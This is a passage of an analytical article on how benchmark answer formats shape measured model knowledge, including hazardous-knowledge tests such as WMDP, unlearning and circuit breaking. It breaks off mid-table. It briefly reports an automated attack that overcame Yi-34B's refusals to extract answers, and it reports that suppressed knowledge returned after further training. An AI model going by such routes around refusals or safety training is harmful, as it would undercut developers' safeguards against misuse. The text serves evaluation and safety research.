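One way to apply this to a language model is to ask it what percentage of a category has the attribute, and what percentage of things with the attribute belong to the category. This would be better than using the probability that the model writes "fast" after "Airplanes are", which is not its estimate of how many airplanes are fast. That probability depends on what people tend to write, and they seldom write that airplanes have wings, although nearly all do. The equation for V, G and W above doesn't cover this case, because it links two ways of asking about the same answer, while Bayes' rule links two different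 questions, one from category to attribute and the other from attribute to category.

None of the studies described so far tests a current model on both kinds of question about the same categories. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) came closest in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, but they tested models that are now very old, such as GPT-2 and BERT. They used 565 items from ten categories, including birds, tools and furniture. In one test, they measured how likely a model was to complete "A robin is a" with "bird". In the other, they gave it a sentence with a made-up word, "Robins can dax", and measured the probability of "All birds can dax".

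Misra and colleagues compared the results with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. People rate robins as more typical birds than penguins, for example. Agreement was modest in both tests, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.41 in the first. Agreeing with people about which birds are typical is different from classifying birds correctly, and neither test measured knowledge of a category's attributes. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that fails to classify something still knows what such things are like.

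A direct test would also have to separate the direction of the question from its format. Lemons would need at least four questions:

| | Complete the sentence | Judge the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | "A sour yellow citrus fruit is a ..." | "Is a sour yellow citrus fruit a lemon?" |
| Attribute prediction | "The colour of a ripe lemon is ..." | "Are ripe lemons yellow?" |

Suppose a model were tested on many categories, with suitable false statements mixed in. If it did badly on classification questions but well on attribute questions in both formats, its knowledge would probably run in one direction, as Ines's does. If it did badly only at completing sentences, the format would more likely be the cause. Comparing "The colour of a ripe lemon is ..." with "Is a sour yellow citrus fruit a lemon?" would not show which explanation is right, because the two questions differ in both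 direction and format.

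## Multiple-choice and open-ended questions, including tests of hazardous knowledge

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because a computer can mark them instantly. But the options can make a question easier in ways that have little to do with its subject. Someone who has forgotten the capital of Australia may recognise Canberra in a list, rule out the other cities, or guess. An open question offers none of this help, but a marker may fail someone who knows the answer and words it badly. Testers can measure how much the format matters by giving a model the same questions with and without options.

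### The same questions with and without options

Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, used language models to generate 1,080 questions about 360 recordings lasting from ten minutes to 2.7 hours. The questions cover what happens in the recordings, when it happens and what it means. Each question has a multiple-choice version with four options and an open version. Other language models graded the open answers against a list of points, giving full weight to points that answered the question and half weight to supporting details.

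The matched comparison covers five commercial models, three from Google's Gemini series and two from Alibaba's Qwen. An open answer passed if it earned at least 80% of the available credit and failed if it earned 20% or less. About 39% of answers fell in between. The table shows the rest, as percentages of all model-question pairs.

| | Passed the open question | Failed the open question |
|---|---|---|
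| Passed multiple choice | 21% | 19% |
| Failed multiple choice | 6% | 15% |

Testing only with multiple choice would miss the knowledge in the 6%, where a model gave a good answer in its own words but chose a wrong option. The 19% is harder to interpret and probably includes two kinds of case. If the options helped a model recognise something it had taken in from the recording, the open question missed that knowledge. If the model guessed, or worked out the answer from the wording of the options, multiple choice overstated what it knew.

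Guessing may account for roughly 5 to 10 of the 19 points. Suppose the models had no idea about the questions they failed in both formats. A model that guesses blindly among four options is wrong three times for every time it is right, so 15 points of wrong guesses would imply about 5 points of correct ones. But models can often do better than blind guessing. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the questions and options without the recordings, it chose correctly 40.9% of the time. At that rate, 15 points of wrong answers would imply about 10 points of correct ones, leaving about 9 of the 19 points unexplained. This estimate is rough because it applies one model's average to questions that may be harder than average.

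The 40.9% is also surprising because Huang and colleagues had tried to prevent it by discarding every question that a language model could answer from the question and options alone. Evidently, the remaining questions can still contain clues that one model fails to use but another can.

Options can help a model without giving the answer away, as one question about when the first customer in a recording starts to speak shows. All five models chose the right time, 8:12, from four options. Without the options, their answers ranged from 1:14 to 8:44, and none was within the five seconds the graders allowed. The models can't simply have chosen the option closest to their own estimate, because for all five that option was wrong. They may instead have checked what was happening at each of the four times. Two models quoted the customer's opening words in their open answers, so they had found the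 right moment but gave the wrong time for it.

This was typical of questions about when something happens, on which the models' open-ended scores were 53% of their multiple-choice scores. On counting questions, the models did about equally badly in both formats.

Multiple-choice options can also mislead models, so that the test misses something they can do. On another question, all five models summarized a recording correctly in their own words, but none chose the correct summary from the options. Four chose a more dramatic alternative.

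Across all the questions, success in one format only weakly predicted success in the other. Open-ended answers earned an average of 54% of the available credit when the model had chosen the right multiple-choice option, and 34% when it had chosen a wrong one.

Some of the partial credit may reflect the grading more than the models. Almost all the supporting details required a time as well as a fact, although the grading instructions don't require models to give times. An answer that gets the main point and two supporting details right but mentions no times would score 0.75, just short of a pass, if both details required one. Some of the 39% may therefore be answers that an ordinary listener would accept.

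### Video questions and the help that options give

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) made a similar comparison in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, using six benchmarks of questions about videos. They tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with the answer options, without them, and with the options but no video. Two language models separately judged the open answers. Another model, which couldn't see the video, then matched each open answer to the closest option. The table's figures are percentages.

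| | Guessing | Options, no video | Options and video | Open answer (two judges) | Open answer matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 63.2 / 54.0 | 77.1 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 22.6 / 30.2 | 73.9 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 63.8 / 56.0 | 67.7 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 64.2 / 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 65.6 / 64.5 | 69.8 |
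| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 43.6 / 38.0 | 49.3 |

The model scored between 10 and 58 points higher with answer options on every benchmark. The largest gap, on EgoSchema, comes mostly from strict marking. The judges rated each answer from 0 to 100, and Piercy and colleagues counted only ratings of 80 or more as correct. The average rating on EgoSchema was 58, so many of the answers marked wrong must have been partly right. Matching each of the same answers to the closest option gave 73.9%, close to the score with options. But matching is lenient, because a vague answer only has to be closer to the right option than to the others.

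Without the video, the model still beat guessing on all six benchmarks. After correcting for chance, it kept an average of 29% of the score it got with the video, ranging from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema. Some of that remaining score reflects ordinary background knowledge. If asked why a man in a kitchen picks up a knife, most people would choose "to cut vegetables" without watching him. Some of it comes from the way people or models write wrong options. A simple rule that used only the text of the questions and options, without an AI model, beat chance by 3 to 10 points. Shuffling the options or replacing their letters with numbers changed no score by more than 1.3 points, so the position of the right answer wasn't the clue.

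Piercy and colleagues also tested when the options help, using three agents, programs that search a video step by step before they answer. Each agent saw the options only after its search, when it had to choose its final answer. On all six benchmarks, every agent scored within 3.4 points of what it scored when it had the options from the start, so the options did little to guide the search. The agents had usually gathered enough evidence to choose the right option even when they wrote an inadequate open answer. That suggests the open questions missed some of what the agents had found, although clues in the options could still have helped them with the final choice. One of the three agents is proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat that part of the test.

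In a much simpler case, QBench-Video's official scoring program made answers in the wrong form look like ignorance. It accepted only a bare letter, but in one run without the video, the model put its letter in brackets in 562 of its 868 answers. The official program scored that run at 17.3%, while a program that recognised more ways of writing the answer scored it at 50.8%. A tester could have noticed the problem because 17.3% is far below the 37.3% expected from guessing. The same mistake would be much harder to spot on a test where guessing scores close to zero.

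### Formats that suit some models and some questions

The usual way to test a model with a multiple-choice question is to list the options and have the model pick a letter. Another method omits the list and measures the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 22 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families.

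The better method depended on the benchmark. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions that Mancoridis and colleagues also used, the models averaged 63.6% by picking letters and 40.1% by continuation. On HellaSwag, which asks which event most plausibly comes next in a short description, they averaged 34.4% by picking letters and 70.8% by continuation, or 0.13 and 0.61 after correcting for chance. A tester who used only letters would have concluded that these models could barely predict what happens next in everyday situations.

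Lee and colleagues' explanation is that models learn by continuing text, so tasks of that kind suit them. A question such as "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" makes little sense unless the model can see the answer options. Giving the models up to ten solved examples reduced the differences but usually didn't remove them.

Lee and colleagues then tried to choose the better method for each question. Rules based on how people would classify the questions lowered scores on nearly all the benchmarks, but a small program trained on the models' own results raised scores on three benchmarks by 6 to 7 points over the best single method. The researchers take this as evidence that fixed formats often underestimate models.

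That conclusion is doubtful, because they describe the program as also receiving the position of the correct answer. A program given the answer can pick whichever method happened to get the question right. If two methods each guess independently between two options, at least one of them is right 75% of the time, so the program can score 75% from guesses alone. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, the smallest Qwen model scored 52.9% with the better of the two methods and 81.2% with the selection program. The program much more likely picked out lucky guesses than showed that a model close to chance had known most of the answers. This problem doesn't affect the differences between the two methods when each is used alone.

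Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, compared two answer formats in both people and models. Their puzzles show a three-by-three grid of letters and symbols, and the solver has to work out the pattern to fill in one missing cell. In one version, the solver chooses from eight options. In the other, the solver writes the answer, and a program checks whether it fits the pattern. The table gives results for people and for the three models whose scores Haznitrama and colleagues single out.

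| | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, chance-corrected | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 43.0% | 0.35 | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 0.47 | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 0.50 | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 0.65 | 55.5% |

Without answer options, the people's average score barely changed, while Claude's fell by 17.5 points and GPT-5's rose by 6.5. Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5 in multiple choice, but GPT-5 scored far higher in free answers. GPT-5's gain is a clear sign that options don't always help, since without them it could no longer score by guessing.

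The contrast with people is much less certain. Only nine people took each version, and their scores varied a lot. If different people took the two versions, the true average change for people could be anywhere from a drop of about 16 points to a rise of about 19, a range that includes the changes in GPT-5's and Grok's scores. People's scores also look less stable after correcting for chance, rising from 0.35 to 0.44 when the answer options are removed.

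Haznitrama and colleagues also let GPT-5 reason in writing before it answered, but turned this off for Claude and Grok because their reasoning had used up the space allowed for an answer. In a separate comparison of four models, turning reasoning off clearly raised multiple-choice scores but had mixed effects on free answers. Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives a model more opportunity to reason its way to a wrong option. Some models may also have run out of space before choosing a letter. Either way, part of the difference between GPT-5 and the other two could come from reasoning rather than the answer format.

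### A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge

These problems matter more when a test is meant to show whether a model could help someone cause mass casualties. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a widely used test of this kind, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), in *The WMDP Benchmark* so that researchers outside the large AI companies could measure hazardous knowledge. In one version of the paper, the test has 4,157 questions, of which 1,520 are about biology, 2,225 about cybersecurity and 412 about chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, each with four options, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

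Publishing questions about truly dangerous information would spread it. Li and colleagues therefore wrote proxy questions on material that leads up to such information, lies close to it or forms a part of it, and removed any question that experts considered sensitive. They then compared the public questions with 122 biology questions that they had removed for this reason and kept private. Two models scored about the same on both sets, both before and after training meant to remove the knowledge. This is good evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for more sensitive ones. But the private questions were also multiple-choice, so the comparison can't show whether that format misses or overstates knowledge.

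Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score on WMDP isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of a real attack. They consider a low score more informative, since a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help. They also criticise other dangerous-capability tests for covering so few routes to harm that a low score doesn't guarantee safety. WMDP covers many more topics, but it uses only one task format.

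Their own experiments show why that could be a problem. They developed a method of *unlearning*, which is further training that makes a finished model lose particular knowledge. The method cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, or from 0.54 to 0.06 after correcting for chance. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Because a model might know more than its answers reveal, Li and colleagues also trained probes to find the right answers in its internal activity. The probes did only slightly better than chance.

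This is stronger evidence than the answers alone, but the probes still had to pick one of four options. Both tests might have missed knowledge that the model could use in a free explanation but that didn't help it choose a letter. The probes were also very simple, so they could have missed information that the model stored in a more complicated form.

Multiple choice can also overstate hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Someone who knows no biology could therefore get a chance-corrected score of 0.28 without reading the questions. The usual correction for guessing doesn't remove this advantage, because it assumes that anyone who doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any option.

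### Two harder versions for models trained on filtered text

O'Brien and colleagues needed a better test because they wanted to know whether removing a dangerous subject from a model's training text keeps the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on all the text and others after filtering out documents related to hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

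O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores only four points lower, so the original test would have been a poor way to tell a model with some knowledge from one with none. They made two versions that were harder to pass without knowledge.

For the first version, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models only the answer options, without the questions, and removed the items these models could still answer correctly. This left 868 multiple-choice questions. The second version is a completion test with 1,076 questions. The model is given each question without options, and its score depends on the probability it assigns to each possible answer, adjusted for length. For this version, they removed questions that make sense only beside their options, such as those with the answer "All of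 the above".

They compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which further trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous material. On the harder multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, but the models with circuit breaking scored lower still. On the completion test, the filtered models did no better than chance and slightly worse than the models with circuit breaking. Because lower scores suggest a better safeguard, a tester who used only one format would have preferred circuit breaking if it was multiple choice and filtering if it was completion.

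There are two plausible reasons why the filtered models beat chance only in multiple choice. They may have used clues left in the answer options, together with general biology that the filter hadn't removed. Or they may have had some hazardous knowledge that the completion test wasn't sensitive enough to detect. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because Lee and colleagues found that ordinary models lost more than 20 points on MMLU when they had to answer by continuation, although their knowledge hadn't changed. The filtered models therefore need to be compared with the unfiltered model, because a chance-level score is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing if a model trained on the material also does badly.

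O'Brien and colleagues' other results fit the first explanation better. To try to raise the models' scores, they used a small set of questions to find changes to the models' internal activity that made the right answers more likely. The changes worked surprisingly well in multiple choice but not in the completion test. If they had uncovered hidden facts, scores should have risen in both formats. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the changes made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general.

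A failed experiment also suggests that a higher score on a test of hazardous knowledge doesn't always mean a model knows more. Researchers trained filtered models on documents about hazardous biology that another model had rewritten to make them false, expecting this to make the filtered models even less useful to an attacker. Instead, their scores on the hazardous biology tests often went up. The documents probably familiarized the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them rule out implausible answers, though the rewriting may also have left some true facts in place.

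The comparison has two limitations. O'Brien and colleagues removed different questions from each version, so a difference in scores could come partly from the choice of questions. And the completion test still compares answers that the researchers supplied. The model never has to write its own, so neither version shows what it could explain to a person who asked.

### Low scores that later training reverses

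Another way to find out whether a low score reflects missing knowledge is to train the model further on something unrelated. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia articles that weren't selected for biology. The scores of models with circuit breaking quickly rose again. The articles were unlikely to have taught them specialised facts, so these models must already have had most of the knowledge, and the earlier tests in both formats had missed it. The filtered models' scores didn't change, as one would expect if they had never learned the material.

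This is a reason to doubt Li and colleagues' claim that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks hazardous knowledge. The claim is more convincing for a model that never read the relevant documents than for one that learned from them and was then trained to suppress that knowledge. Changing the task format doesn't always expose such suppression, so a tester who compares only multiple choice and completion may get two low scores and wrongly treat them as confirming each other.

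A model that lacks hazardous knowledge may still be able to use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write another 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. Filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Because the summary contains the answer, this tests reading rather than stored knowledge, but the result matters for models that can search the internet. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may add little. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the summary, which shows that a low score can also come from failing to use available information.

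### Questions that a model refuses to answer

Developers train most public models to refuse dangerous requests. A model can refuse when it writes a reply to an open-ended question, but WMDP scores multiple-choice questions without a written reply. It takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as the answer, so the model can't refuse.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions but refuses a random 90 of the 100 when they are open-ended. It answers the other ten and gets six right, so it scores 6%. On a four-option multiple-choice version, it answers every question and gets the 60 it knows plus a quarter of the other 40, which gives 70%, or 60% after correcting for chance. The corrected score reflects what the model knows, while the open-ended score is lower because it also reflects how often the model refuses.

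The tester could instead mark only the ten questions that the model answered, which gives 60%. This works here only because the refusals are unrelated to what the model knows. In practice, a model is more likely to refuse the questions that sound most dangerous, so the ones it answers may be easier or harder than the rest. Reporting refusals separately from wrong answers is therefore better than leaving them out or counting them as ignorance.

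Li and colleagues showed on a small scale that refusals can hide knowledge. They slightly reworded one biology question and one cybersecurity question so that Yi-34B, an open model, refused to answer. An automated attack designed to overcome refusals soon got the correct answers. Two questions can't show how often this happens, but in both cases it would have been wrong to count the refusal as a lack of knowledge. After unlearning, the same attack produced only gibberish. The attack had failed, but the model may still have had some of the knowledge, because an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activity could produce gibberish without removing everything the model knew.

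Refusals can also distort tests of harmless knowledge, as they did when Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 Nano about obscure facts.

Both kinds of score are useful for a decision about release. A model that refuses reliably protects people who might be harmed by its answers, whatever it knows. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, someone else can train the refusals away, and then the score from a format without refusals is the better guide to the danger.

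Adding a "don't know" option brings some of the same uncertainty into multiple choice. A model trained to forget a subject may choose that option because it lacks the answer, or because its training rewarded the choice. A tester can tell these apart by asking the same questions without the option. If the model then answers correctly much more often than guessing and clues in the wording would explain, it still has at least some of the knowledge.

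## Fifty-six benchmarks compared: does format or subject matter explain the rankings?

Putting the same questions in two formats shows how much format matters on one test. To look for format effects across many tests, researchers can run many models on existing benchmarks and compare the rankings. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in much the same order, even if only one is multiple choice. If the ranking on a reasoning benchmark is instead closer to the ranking on an unrelated benchmark in the same format, the format is probably affecting the scores.

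Psychologists developed this kind of check for tests of people. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) points out that every test combines a *trait*, which the tester wants to measure, with a method of measuring it. A single test can't separate the trait from the method, so the paper recommends measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each and comparing all the results.

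### Two subjects tested with words and with pictures

One of their examples comes from tests of mechanical and electrical facts, each with a verbal and a pictorial version. The table shows the correlation between people's scores on each pair of tests.

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | 0.61 | 0.45 | |
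| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Tests in the same format correlated slightly more strongly than tests of the same subject. The two verbal tests correlated at 0.63 and the two pictorial tests at 0.64, although each pair covered different subjects. The two mechanical tests correlated at 0.61 and the two electrical tests at 0.51. Tests of the same subject would have correlated more strongly than tests of different subjects if the scores reflected only knowledge of the subjects. The pattern is a *method effect*, in which part of a score comes from the method of measurement rather than the thing measured. In most of the published data that Campbell and Fiske examined, the method accounted for more of the variation in scores than the trait did.

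Even tests that shared neither a subject nor a type of item correlated at 0.45 and 0.49. People who had worked in industry may have known more about both subjects. The tests may also have shared a method, since they all used multiple choice, and some people are better at taking tests or try harder. Campbell and Fiske say that choosing between these explanations requires more varied tests.

Language models show a strong method effect on personality questionnaires. These often include statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry a lot" and "I am usually calm". Let t be how anxious a respondent is, and b be a tendency to agree with any statement. Average agreement is then roughly b + t for the first kind of statement and b − t for the second. If b and t are unrelated, the covariance of the two averages across respondents, which has the same sign as their correlation, is

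variance of b − variance of t

It is negative if respondents differ mainly in anxiety, and positive if they differ mainly in how readily they agree. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reports that people differ mainly in anxiety and other traits, while models differ mainly in their tendency to agree or disagree. So when one model looks more neurotic than another, the difference is mostly in how readily they agree with questionnaire items.

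### Ranking 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks into eleven concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal, according to what each benchmark's developers said it measured.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the models, which is 1 if the models come in the same order on both benchmarks and −1 if the order is reversed. They excluded four benchmarks on which the best model scored barely higher than the median one, since such scores can't rank models reliably. They excluded another four because the required answer format had distorted the rankings, which left 48.

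Desai and colleagues found the format problem by comparing their results with those of HELM, an earlier large study of benchmarks. The two studies had three models and fourteen benchmarks in common. HELM's prompts included solved examples, which showed models the form an answer should take, while Desai and colleagues' prompts gave only instructions. On the four excluded benchmarks, the correlation between the two studies' results averaged only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on the other ten.

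These averages are weak evidence by themselves. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Desai and colleagues excluded these four benchmarks because their model rankings disagreed with HELM's, so their averages were bound to be low.

The models' answers are much better evidence. One of the four excluded benchmarks, bAbI, has questions about getting from one room to another. The instructions told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions could not get them right, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. On another of the four benchmarks, one model produced nothing that the scoring program could mark. These scores measure very little of what the models could do.

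### What the regression coefficients mean

To measure the effect of format, Desai and colleagues looked at the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers that a program compares with a reference answer, and free answers that another language model judges. They then used a regression to predict how strongly each pair of benchmarks would correlate, based on whether the two shared a format and whether they shared a concept.

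The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. If each is a simple yes-or-no variable and the correlations are in their original units, the prediction is

correlation = baseline + 0.275 (if the format is the same) + 0.138 (if the concept is the same)

If the baseline correlation were 0.20, the predicted correlation would be about 0.34 for two benchmarks that share only a concept, about 0.48 for two that share only a format, and about 0.61 for two that share both. Desai and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the variables first. If they did, the coefficients would be in standard deviations, but format would still be the stronger predictor. Either way, the format coefficient of 0.275 doesn't mean that format determines 27.5% of a model's score.

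Another version of the regression used only two formats, answers marked by an AI judge and everything else. The coefficient for format rose to 0.526, while the one for a shared concept fell to −0.058. With AI judging controlled for, a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation between two benchmarks.

The choice of benchmarks makes it hard to separate format from subject matter, which weakens this apparent evidence that format matters more. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks used an AI judge and none of the ten reasoning and comprehension benchmarks did, so the benchmarks marked by an AI judge are almost the same ones that test refusal.

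Twenty benchmarks make 190 pairs. In 155 of them, the two benchmarks match on both concept and use of an AI judge, or on neither, so these pairs can't be used to tell which of the two factors matters. Of the other 35 pairs, 16 combine a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark. Models that do well on one usually do well on the other, and the regression treats that agreement as an effect of not using an AI judge. The remaining 19 pairs all include the only multiple-choice refusal test. The 0.526 therefore partly measures how much refusing differs from reasoning.

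This problem affects the regression with three formats less, because the reasoning benchmarks include both multiple choice and free answers. But when Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by how similarly they ranked models, those two formats did not separate cleanly. The clear division was between benchmarks with an AI judge and the rest. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the difference between picking an option and writing an answer, where tests that used the same questions in both formats found large gaps.

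The results hardly changed when a different model judged the answers on four of the benchmarks. Weak older models don't explain the difference between the format and concept coefficients, because it was larger among models released from October 2024 onwards (0.84) than among earlier ones (0.43). Both checks used the same set of benchmarks, so neither can separate the effect of refusal from the effect of using an AI judge.

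### The refusal test in multiple choice

The only multiple-choice refusal benchmark comes from *SG-Bench* (2024), a set of safety tests by Mou, Zhang and Ye. Its ranking of models was closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of other refusal benchmarks. For example, it correlated at 0.50 with a set of logic problems from the American law school admission test. Desai and colleagues present this as a case where format outweighed concept.

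But the multiple-choice test differs from the other refusal tests in more than format. In the others, a model receives a harmful request and either complies or doesn't. In the multiple-choice test, it chooses between two options, and *SG-Bench* classes this as a test of whether models can tell safe from unsafe. A model could easily pick the safer option and still help with the same request when a user makes it. That would be a difference between what the model knows and what it does, and a tester who wants to predict its behavior should not treat it as measurement error.

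The multiple-choice refusal test and the law school problems rank models similarly but seem to depend on partly different abilities, which suggests that the refusal test measures more than reasoning. Desai and colleagues predicted models' answers to individual questions using either one ability score for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate score for each. For this pair, separate scores improved the predictions by more than they typically did for a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark.

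Campbell and Fiske list three reasons why two tests of the same trait may disagree. Both tests may be bad, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. The third seems most likely for "refusal" here, since recognising a safe answer and declining a request are different skills.

### Race and gender bias

The tests of bias come closer to Campbell and Fiske's design, because several benchmarks measure bias about both race and gender. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark agreed far more closely than gender scores from two different benchmarks, the opposite of what would be expected if the scores mainly reflected the kind of bias. On average, the correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark than between scores for the same target (race or gender).

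A model that is biased about race may well be biased about gender too, which would explain some of the agreement within a benchmark. But a general tendency like that should also appear across benchmarks, so it can't easily explain such a large difference. The difference is the study's clearest method effect, but it reflects every choice made in building a benchmark, including the situations in the questions, the definition of bias and the scoring method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of task format.

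A wrong answer on BBQ, one of these benchmarks, can also have more than one cause. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at noticing what a text leaves out. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, and concluded that BBQ may measure reasoning. By their own argument, though, format could contribute to this correlation, since BBQ is multiple choice and scored by the share of correct answers, like several of the reasoning tests. This matters in practice because BBQ was the only bias benchmark from their collection that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

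### General ability and vague concepts

A few models are better than others at nearly everything, which makes these correlations hard to interpret. Kearns found that the main "capability" researchers extract from benchmark scores using standard statistical methods appears to be a stand-in for model size. Two benchmarks can therefore rank models similarly even if they share neither format nor subject matter, just as people's scores on verbal items about mechanics and pictorial items about electricity were correlated.

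General ability probably explains why the capability concepts were so hard to tell apart. When summarization is excluded, two benchmarks of the same capability correlated no more strongly, on average, than two benchmarks of different capabilities. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability and suggest that future work do so statistically. Without that correction, part of the apparent effect of format may come from comparing tests that depend heavily on general ability with tests that don't.

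Scores on safety benchmarks were much less correlated with one another, and some pairs of tests for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content were negatively correlated. The tests may be poor, but developers also use the same word for different things. One bias benchmark gives models higher scores for treating groups alike, while another gives them higher scores for treating groups differently where the situation calls for it. A low correlation between those two is therefore not evidence of a method effect.

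Format alone doesn't explain the rankings. Benchmarks for refusal and for over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) both use free-form answers and an AI judge, yet their rankings correlated at −0.42. A model that refuses readily does well on the first and badly on the second.

### Why rankings can't reveal a miss

Even a perfect study of rankings would not show whether a test had missed what a particular model knows. Suppose three models know the answers to 90, 70 and 50 of 100 questions, but a badly designed format lets each get only half of those right, so they score 45, 35 and 25. The test has missed half of what every model knows, yet the correlation is 1 because the order is unchanged. The correlation can also fall to −1 when the test has missed nothing. Suppose the models know 70, 71 and 72 answers, and lucky guesses raise the first score to 74 and the second to 73, while the third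 stays at 72. The order is then reversed.

The bAbI questions with two-word answers are a real example of the first kind. The 47 models that scored zero on them are tied, whether or not they could work out the route from the office to the garden.

A low rank is ambiguous in the same way. Desai and colleagues had models write their answers to the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge, and counted refusals as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, so it could score at most 33.4%, even if it knew every answer. Testing it on matched items in a format that doesn't let it refuse would measure what it knows better than its rank does.

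## How a safety test battery can vary task type

Developers usually judge whether a model is dangerous by running a *test battery*, a set of tests whose results they consider together. Biology batteries already mix several task formats, but they seldom test the same knowledge in more than one.

### The formats in developers' biology tests

Before publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI ran the five biology tests described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). One required long answers about how someone might create a biological threat, which another AI model graded against a rubric, a list of what a good answer contains. Two required short written answers about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, and two were multiple choice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, provided four more tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of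 Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that three of these were multiple-choice tests in which several options can be right, while the fourth had 70 open questions graded by rubric.

Questions with several right options are hard to answer by guessing, but they also give low scores to models with partial knowledge. In SecureBio's virology test, each question describes a laboratory problem and gives four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. If a model judges single statements correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it would score 0.8⁵, or about 33%, on questions with five statements. Tossing a coin for each statement would score about 3%.

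Experts also score low on the current virology test, averaging 22%, whereas OpenAI's 2025 card gives a human average of 40% for an earlier version. Both the questions and the scoring rule changed between versions, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference. A developer can't apply a threshold based on experts' scores on one version of a test to another version.

Most of the biology tests in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) were multiple choice. The report covers four open models, including CWM, a coding model with 32 billion parameters. CWM and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes gave answers in the wrong format, so Meta had another language model extract the intended answer before scoring.

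Meta also used two versions of a test of laboratory knowledge related to dangerous organisms. One had 200 questions with a single right answer, and the other had 100 questions with several right answers. CWM scored 69.5% on the first and 28.7% on the second, while gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% and 42.2%. The four models ranked in the same order on both versions, but the gap between CWM and gpt-oss-120b was 7 points on the first and 13.5 on the second, so the first version alone might make them look nearly equal. The margins of error were 5 to 9 points and the two versions had different questions, so the scoring rule is only one possible explanation for the wider gap.

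### Two subjects, two formats and no shared questions

At first glance, the four biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure two traits by two methods each, as Campbell and Fiske recommended. Two tests cover laboratory skills, and the other two cover troubleshooting and *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by doing a job and seldom write down. In each pair, the model chooses from given answers on one test and writes its own on the other. The table gives Astra's score, its score with every refusal counted as correct, and the threshold at which OpenAI becomes concerned.

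| | Choosing from given answers | Writing a short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory skills | 55.8% / 63.1% / 31% | 41.4% / 45.4% / 54% |
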